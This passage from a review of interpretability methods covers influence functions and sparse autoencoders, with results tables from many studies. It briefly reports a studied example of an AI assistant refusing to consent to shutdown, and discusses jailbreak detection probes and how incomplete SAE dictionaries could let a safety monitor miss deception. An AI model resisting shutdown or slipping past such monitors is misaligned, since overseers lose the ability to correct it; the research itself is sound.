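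This claim was easier to test than most in interpretability, because the estimates could be checked by *leave-one-out retraining* (deleting an example, training again and measuring the change). Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran this test on networks of increasing size in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For a given test image, they took the 40 training examples with the highest estimated influence and compared each estimate with the measured effect of removing that example. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss. *Weight decay* is a penalty on large weights, which increases the curvature of J.

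| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, none | CIFAR-10 photographs, weight decay | CIFAR-10 photographs, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlations fell from the shallowest network to the deepest. Weight decay helped every network on digits, but three of the five did better without it on photographs. On the small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and they were much lower for training examples with modest estimated influence than for those with the highest.

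Influence estimates had sources of error besides the approximate Hessian. Basu and colleagues also trained tiny networks on a dataset of iris flowers, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. The correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. Widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

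They then tried ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, and found correlations below 0.15 for both test images. But the retraining results they used to check the estimates were also unreliable here. When they trained the network for two more passes through all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

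### What the estimates do approximate

In most of these tests, "retraining" meant continuing from the finished network for a short time, because starting from scratch takes so much longer. Basu and colleagues checked this shortcut and found that it gave similar results. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found large differences between the two. They divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts:

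- The *warm-start gap* arises because retraining from random weights can end in a different minimum, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the current weights.
- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty on moving the weights.
- The *non-convergence gap* arises when training stopped early. Further training then changes the network a lot even if no example is missing.
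- The *linearization error* comes from treating a curved response as a straight line.
- The *solver error* comes from approximating H⁻¹∇L(z).

The first three parts dominated in neural networks, on tasks from regression to language modelling. Bae and colleagues call these parts "gaps" because they are differences between two questions, and use "error" only for the other two.

In the example with ten numbers, damping with λ = 1 gives an estimate of (1/10) × (−9)/(1 + 1) = −0.45, less than half the true change of −1.0. But if moving θ by a distance d incurred an extra penalty of ½λd², removing the 14 would change θ by −9/19, or about −0.47. The damped estimate is therefore quite accurate for the problem with this penalty.

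For a network, Bae and colleagues define the corresponding problem as finding the weights θ′ that minimize

(1/N) Σ D(new prediction, old prediction) − (1/N) L(z) + (λ/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

The sum runs over all training examples. D measures how far a prediction has moved from the trained network's, and for the loss ½(θ − x)² it is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to their trained values. The solution describes how the trained network would change if it got worse on z but kept its other predictions nearly the same. Bae and colleagues call it the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF).

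They tested how well influence estimates matched each of the three targets on handwritten digits, again using rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

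They removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are imprecise. They also chose the examples at random, whereas Basu and colleagues had chosen the ones with the highest estimates. This difference may explain some of the lower correlations with retraining. Even so, the PBRF's advantage is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

This match shows that influence functions compute something well defined, but not that they predict the result of retraining, as originally claimed. Bae and colleagues built the PBRF from approximations that users of influence functions were already making, so a good match was to be expected. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which doesn't require exact retraining. But a publisher who wants to know what a model would have written without a certain book in its training data still has no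 answer. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a classical way to avoid that form's unrealistic assumptions.

### Influence in large language models

Computing power was the other obstacle. Before 2023, the largest model anyone had studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended them to models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating the Hessian with a method called EK-FAC.

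EK-FAC handles each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that part using two tables of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs do. Software can invert the two tables separately, and a further step corrects the approximation's curvature in each direction. For this part of the calculation, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than older methods and about as accurate.

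In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalize more abstractly. They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, which counts against the idea that typical outputs come from memorizing a few. Surprisingly, a passage lost nearly all its influence when its key phrases appeared in the reverse order.

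The experiments checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, and Grosse and colleagues say they did not study how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They didn't retrain a 52-billion-parameter model without the Hal passage. The conclusion about abstraction therefore depends partly on people seeing a theme in the top results, as early neuron labels did. Grosse and colleagues also searched only a fraction of the training text and included only the MLP layers. They calculated influence for pretrained models, although the assistant in the example was fine-tuned.

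Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, got much worse results. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then asked which training example had most influenced a harmful answer. When half the examples were harmful, three influence methods ranked a harmful one first in 92.5 to 95 per cent of cases on Llama. When only 8 per cent were harmful, that fell to 0.1 to 7.3 per cent, no better than picking at random. A much simpler method, which looks for the training example with the most similar activations, scored 97.7 per cent.

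These tests assume that the most influential example comes from the same category as the answer, which favours methods that measure similarity. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning models on the examples each method selected. On two of three tasks, the examples chosen for their similar activations produced better models, and on the third all the methods did about equally well. They did not test EK-FAC.

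Their explanations for the failure are less convincing. They argue that damping outweighs the Hessian, leaving little more than a comparison of gradients. That is true only in directions where the curvature is small compared with λ. If the curvature is 10 and λ is 0.1, the damped inverse is about 0.1, but without the Hessian it would be 10. They also observe that fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data moved the weights the same distance, about 0.13, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe. But the influence formula also uses the direction of the movement, through the gradient of the test loss.

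*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients agreed little overall with those based on activations, text similarity or shared words. So a similarity search that takes little compute may be better for finding harmful training data, but it doesn't measure the same thing as an influence function.

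### Following one training run

Retraining is also a blurry test because of random seeds. A seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, so training twice on the same data can produce different networks. Let f be the test loss after training and f̂ an estimate of it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

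A better method can reduce the first part, but no method can predict the second, which is the variation between seeds, from the data. Suppose that removing an example raises the loss by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher would need to train about 20,000 networks with the example and 20,000 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

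Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed and ask how one specific training run would have turned out with different data. They give each training example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the final test loss f responds to each weight, then extends that response in a straight line:

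f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

MAGIC computes the original influence function without assuming that training has reached a minimum. The researchers tested it by removing many random sets of 1 per cent of the data, retraining each time and comparing the predicted and actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B with instruction tuning, where existing methods did no better than guessing. Some of MAGIC's lead comes from the choice of target, because the older methods try to predict the average over seeds. But correlations this high show that influence functions can do what their users originally wanted, at least for a known training run and small deletions. The predictions become less accurate when 20 per cent of the data is removed.

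MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model, and it needs a separate calculation for every test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many test examples at once. MAGIC also works only if small changes in the data weights have smooth effects, which isn't true of many standard training set-ups. One solution is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of data used in those first steps.

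Other methods that follow the training run take shortcuts, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how these affect accuracy. Existing formulas assume that every step follows only the current gradient. Most modern models use AdamW, an optimizer that also takes account of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining that left an example out of a single step.

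| Model | Learning rate | Old formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The new formula's rank correlation was higher in every setting, but the first row still showed almost no agreement despite having the largest relative gain. A higher *learning rate* makes each training step larger, which makes the straight-line approximation worse, and the error builds up over the rest of the run. Rounding and hardware caused comparatively small differences.

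### Deleting what the estimates select

Removing many examples at once makes the effect easier to distinguish from the noise. In October 2026, Dai, Zhou and colleagues used this approach in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to study how language models learn grammar. They trained five small models, with 67 million parameters each, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They then used EK-FAC to find the training sentences that most strengthened a model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. For example, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself".

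For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained with the same starting weights and data order. As a control, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting the random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss, averaged over the models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by only 0.3.

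This is much stronger evidence than a list of passages that look relevant, but it validates the selection of a large group of sentences, not the score of any one sentence. The largest losses also tended to be on phenomena the models had barely learned. For one type of question, they chose the grammatical sentence only 31 per cent of the time before the deletion, so retraining may have changed a superficial habit rather than a grasp of grammar.

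The validation required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 hours on data-centre graphics processors. A typical run took 23 hours. At that rate, retraining once without each of the 2.4 million sentences would take about 56 million hours, and these models are tiny by current standards.

In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues asked in *Under the Influence* whether the most influential sentences contain what the model needed to learn. For each grammatical phenomenon, they trained one GPT-2-style model on the full data and another without the sentences that contained the phenomenon. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For each case, they looked at the ten training sentences with the most influence on the correct version of the test sentence relative to the incorrect one.

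In tests of quantifiers after "there are" on the largest models, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86 per cent of the influence methods' top ten examples contained the construction. For reflexive words such as "himself", the best figure was only 30 per cent, while a standard keyword search scored 100 per cent. The influence methods matched or beat the keyword search on the other phenomena. These results come from a single seed.

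A sentence without the phenomenon isn't necessarily a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", and the deletions by Dai and colleagues show that such indirect evidence can matter a lot. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the sentences without the phenomenon were related to it, but they didn't test whether those sentences mattered by deleting them and retraining.

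Facts were harder to trace. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. When Sindlinger and colleagues applied their most consistent method to the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds mentioned only one half. Retraining doesn't give a clear answer here either. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia. When they retrained it without the supporting sentences they could identify, it lost only 261 of those facts.

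## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is easier to check than an influence estimate, which requires training the network again. The SAE produces a copy of each activation, and subtracting the copy from the original gives the SAE's *dark matter*. Tests since 2024 have shown that a language model's performance can depend heavily on this dark matter and that larger SAEs seem to remove only part of it. Training an SAE twice on the same data also produces substantially different latents, which would be a problem even if the copies were perfect.

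### How an SAE copies an activation

An SAE's encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each latent i is:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Because of the ReLU, most latents are inactive on any one token. The resulting list of numbers, nearly all zero, is the *sparse code*. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, each of length 1, in proportion to their activity:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

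Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes a poor copy and the second penalizes activity in the code, with λ setting the balance between them. Whatever the copy lacks is the dark matter ε:

x = x̂ + ε

Suppose x = (4, 2, 0.4), λ = 1 and c = 0, and three latents point along the three axes. (A real dictionary usually has far more directions than x has coordinates.) The code (4, 2, 0.4) copies x perfectly, so its squared error is 0, but its penalty is 6.4, for a loss of 6.4. The code (3.5, 1.5, 0) has a squared error of 0.66 and a penalty of 5, for a loss of 5.66, which is the lowest possible. The copy is therefore (3.5, 1.5, 0), and the part of x it misses, ε, is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

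The trained SAE therefore doesn't reproduce x exactly, even though its dictionary could. It underestimates the two strong latents, a fault called *shrinkage*, and drops the weak one. Many newer SAEs use TopK, which removes the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents. With k = 2, the shrinkage would disappear but the 0.4 would still be lost.

### The promise of 2023 and 2024

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer Anthropic language model with 512 MLP neurons. In the dictionary the paper studied most, which had 4,096 latents, one latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the latent, and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron corresponded to this latent. The latents had a median interpretability score of 12 out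 of 14, compared with 0 for the neurons.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would converge on an idealized set of "true features". They were agnostic about whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

The next year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set that latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of error in computer code. When they raised its activation on correct code, Claude invented an error message.

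These experiments are good evidence that some latents influence the model in the way their labels suggest, but not that the dictionary was complete. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the copies left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE were *dead*, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

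*Scaling Monosemanticity* reported finding latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding the rest with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

### What happens when the copy replaces the original

To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers replace x with x̂ and let the model carry on from there. They usually report the *loss recovered*:

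1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the copy, and L_zero is its loss with the activations set to zero. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79 per cent of the loss with their main dictionary and 94.5 per cent with a dictionary of 131,072 latents. They advised caution about both numbers, partly because each further gain may require many more latents.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, but they considered this measure too generous. Its baseline is the model with the residual stream set to zero, which performs so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good. They instead compared GPT-4 using the reconstruction with intact models, and found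 that training one to the same loss would take 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4.

A sparse autoencoder can recover 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss and still leave it with the loss of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Suppose the loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when zeros replace the activations, and is 2.18 when the autoencoder's copy replaces them. The loss recovered is then 1 − 0.18/10, or 98.2 per cent. But a model's loss falls slowly as training uses more computing power, so lowering it from 2.18 to 2 could well take ten times as much. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 kept only a tenth of its abilities. However, the experiment replaced activations at just one layer, and replacing them at more layers could raise the loss further.

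Variance explained can also be misleading, because it measures the size of the missing part, not how the model uses it. In the example with three coordinates, ε contains only about 3 per cent of x's squared length, but it includes the whole third coordinate. If a later layer uses that coordinate to select between two answers, replacing x with its reconstruction removes the information needed to select one. Standard SAE training does not take later layers into account.

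For a while, SAE errors seemed unusually harmful. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts that Wes Gurnee called them "pathological" after finding that they raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up studies, other researchers made the random changes more realistic by pointing them along the difference between two real activations, and the SAE errors no longer raised the loss more than the random changes did.

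### What the dark matter consists of

Engels and colleagues examined whether the error has any structure. They used existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations, fitting their predictions on 150,000 and testing them on the rest. One linear regression predicted the squared length of ε from x, and another predicted the whole vector:

‖ε‖² ≈ a·x and ε ≈ Bx

The first accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's length, depending on the SAE, and the second for 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error itself. They summarize these results as over 90 per cent of the length and about half of the error.

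Missing latents would produce errors of this kind. If a dictionary has nothing along some direction d, the SAE leaves out (d·x)d, which is a linear function of x. Shrinkage is also partly predictable, but it can't be the main explanation. If B were only correcting shrinkage, its predictions would point almost exactly along x, but their cosine similarity with x was about 0.5. B predicts the error without explaining it, because it is a table of millions of numbers that doesn't identify the missing concepts.

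The *nonlinear error* is the part of an SAE's reconstruction error that can't be predicted linearly from the model's activations. In the middle layers, when the number of active latents was held fixed, it stayed a roughly constant share of the variance as SAEs grew, while the linear part shrank. Larger and smaller SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens. Gao and colleagues had already found that reconstruction error seems to level off above zero as SAEs grow. If these trends continue, adding latents will never eliminate the error completely. That is an extrapolation, though, and in some other layers the nonlinear error did fall somewhat.

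Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. When they added either part back to the copy, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error isn't just harmless noise.

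The differences between the linear and nonlinear parts of the error are modest, and they don't prove that language models store concepts in a nonlinear form. The encoder is nonlinear and so contributes to the nonlinear error. Replacing it with a slower search for the best code reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

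### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE finds the features a model really uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the pairs' overall similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

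"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42 per cent of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents had convincing descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a good description doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latent.

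The share of latents that SAEs had in common fell as the SAEs got larger and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older ReLU design shared more latents than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found an overlap of more than 90 per cent.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared across runs, matching latents by decoder direction alone. The average rate was about 75 per cent, with most latents reappearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing these unstable latents did much less damage to the SAE's copy of the activations and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely they were active. The unstable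 latents also tended to have shallower descriptions, 38.9 per cent of which contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3 per cent for stable latents.

Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not random, even though their individual directions differed. Similarly, two people can describe every point on the same map, one using north and east and the other using north-east and north-west. This overlap is reassuring for a researcher who uses the dictionary as a whole, but less so for one who claims that a particular unstable latent is a concept the model uses.

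### Splitting and absorption

Latents also change with the size of the dictionary. In *feature splitting*, one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. In Claude, one San Francisco latent became two and then eleven as the SAEs grew.

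Bricken and colleagues regarded small dictionaries as useful summaries of the same underlying features. But if the number of San Francisco latents depends on the dictionary size a researcher chooses, counting them doesn't tell us how many concepts Claude has for the city. Some latents also merge while others split, so the larger dictionary is not just a more detailed version of the smaller one.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. In an example that Paulo and Belrose take from earlier work, an SAE has a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The general latent may not activate on "lion", although it should.

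The sparsity penalty can encourage a specific latent to absorb a more general feature. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial letter and one for the animal. Using a separate latent for each direction adds a penalty of 2λ. A single "lion" latent that points halfway between them can reconstruct the activation equally well with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples for the general "starts with L" latent would see words starting with L and have no reason to suspect an exception. A safety monitor based on such a latent could miss the cases that another latent had absorbed.

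### More training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The smaller runs soon came close to the reference on standard measures of how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. Their latents needed much more data to match the reference's, as these results for Gemma-2-2B show. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK.

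| SAE design | Training tokens | Same partner in both comparisons (per cent) | Also similar enough to count as shared (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 |

Having the same partner in both comparisons is weak evidence of a match. In one moderately similar pair, the latent from the small run responded to words about cancer and medical research, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. The last column is more informative, but 100 per cent is an unrealistic target, since even SAEs trained on identical data share only some of their latents. More data didn't consistently reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues recommend small training runs for work that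 depends only on overall performance, and explicit reproducibility checks for claims about individual latents.

### Working with an incomplete dictionary

One response is to train each SAE on a narrower domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained Gemma 2 SAEs on medical questions and answers alone. These explained up to 20 per cent more variance than general SAEs of the same size, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. This supports the idea that much of the linear error comes from concepts that a general SAE has no room for. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, which goes beyond their evidence. They trained on 49 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that fewer than half the latents matched the reference at about that number. A medical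 SAE is also little help to someone looking for a problem in an unexpected place.

Researchers who trace circuits have turned from SAEs to *transcoders*, which are similar but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder's latents therefore approximate the MLP's computation rather than describe a single set of activations. Transcoders still make errors, so many researchers keep the error ε in the circuit as a separate term. This restores the model's original output and shows how much of an effect passes through the unexplained part. Including these terms is more honest than omitting them, but Engels and colleagues note that they are often large and make circuits harder to interpret.

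Another response is to stop expecting a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. That is enough for many purposes. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment doesn't depend on having found every other latent, and a researcher looking for ideas about a model can test each one separately.

An incomplete dictionary is a much more serious problem for claims that something is absent than for claims that it is present. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so verify that it will never lie. If no known deception latent is active, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the relevant information may be in the reconstruction error ε, in another latent that absorbed it, or in a combination of latents that nobody has labelled.

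### Why a perfect copy would not be enough

A small reconstruction error ε doesn't show that an SAE's latents are right, although a large one does show that they are missing something. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly using only one latent at a time, because it could have a separate latent for each possible activation. Such an SAE would reveal nothing about how the model organizes information.

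Limiting the dictionary's size rules out this extreme case but doesn't make the answer unique. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of two features that always occur together. No method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions, because one combined latent reconstructs the data just as well. More generally, if two dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, we can't tell from their reconstruction scores which one is right.

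Evidence about the latents therefore has to come from something other than the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations. Bricken and colleagues used each latent's effect on the model's output, which their SAEs never received in training. When they fixed the Arabic latent at a high value, the model wrote in Arabic script. This supports the label for that latent, but researchers would have to repeat the test for each of the others.

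## Contests between sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

Researchers have also sought outside evidence about SAEs by testing whether they are useful. They choose a task with a measurable outcome, such as recognizing harmful prompts, and compare an SAE with the simplest method that might do the same job. SAEs lost most of these comparisons in early 2025. They have done better at suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to look for, but simple methods are often competitive there too.

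### Detecting harmful intent

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. The team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those with jailbreaks that worked.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A *dense* linear probe uses every dimension of an activation, so it can pick up many accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A *sparse* probe uses only a few latents, and if those represent real concepts such as danger or violence, it should pick up fewer accidental differences.

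The 4,046 training prompts came from published collections of harmful and harmless requests. The team added four jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made other harmful requests harmless by placing them inside an innocent task, such as counting the words in the text. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other collections and used two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

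The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new ones. No single latent fit even the training data well. With about 20 latents, the sparse probe was almost perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Some of the loss came from the dark matter, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. Other possible causes are that "harmful intent" is a loose human category that doesn't reduce to a few of the model's concepts, or that the SAE has latents for the accidental differences too. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

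The sparse autoencoder also helped improve the dense probe. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that one of the best at separating the two training datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe would presumably have learned them.

### A hundred more datasets

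One task could have been a bad match for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers, from logistic regression to small neural networks, trained on the original activations.

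Someone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will sometimes win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore selected a method for each dataset on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this with the baselines alone and again with the SAE probes added:

gain = AUROC(best of baselines and SAE probes) − AUROC(best of baselines)

"Best" here means best on the validation data, so the gain can be negative. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

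SAEs were supposed to help most under difficult conditions, so the team also tried these:

- *Little data:* between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Imbalance:* between 5 and 95 per cent positive examples.
- *Label noise:* up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- *Distribution shift:* eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translations.

Adding SAE probes to the baselines brought no average gain when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced. Validation data is a poor guide to test performance under label noise or distribution shift, so for those conditions the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" shows how a shift can cause this. Its AUROC for detecting sentences that mention living rooms was 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it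 didn't activate at all on the French phrase for "living room".

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier report that SAE probes had a small advantage when they combined information from a whole prompt. These probes beat baselines that read only the last token on 19.6 per cent of datasets, compared with 2.2 per cent for SAE probes that also read only the last token. When the baselines could also combine information from all the tokens, the first figure fell to 8.7 per cent, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing the probes with weaker baselines.

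### Steering against prompting

Researchers can also use SAEs to *steer* a model, changing its activations so that a chosen concept appears in its output, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both steering and detection with 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, which might seem to favour the SAEs.

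One baseline needs little more than subtraction. Average the activations on texts that contain the concept, do the same for texts that don't, and take the difference:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

To detect the concept in a new activation h, compute w·h. To steer, replace h with h + αw, where α sets the strength.

A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Detection scores are AUROC.

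| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

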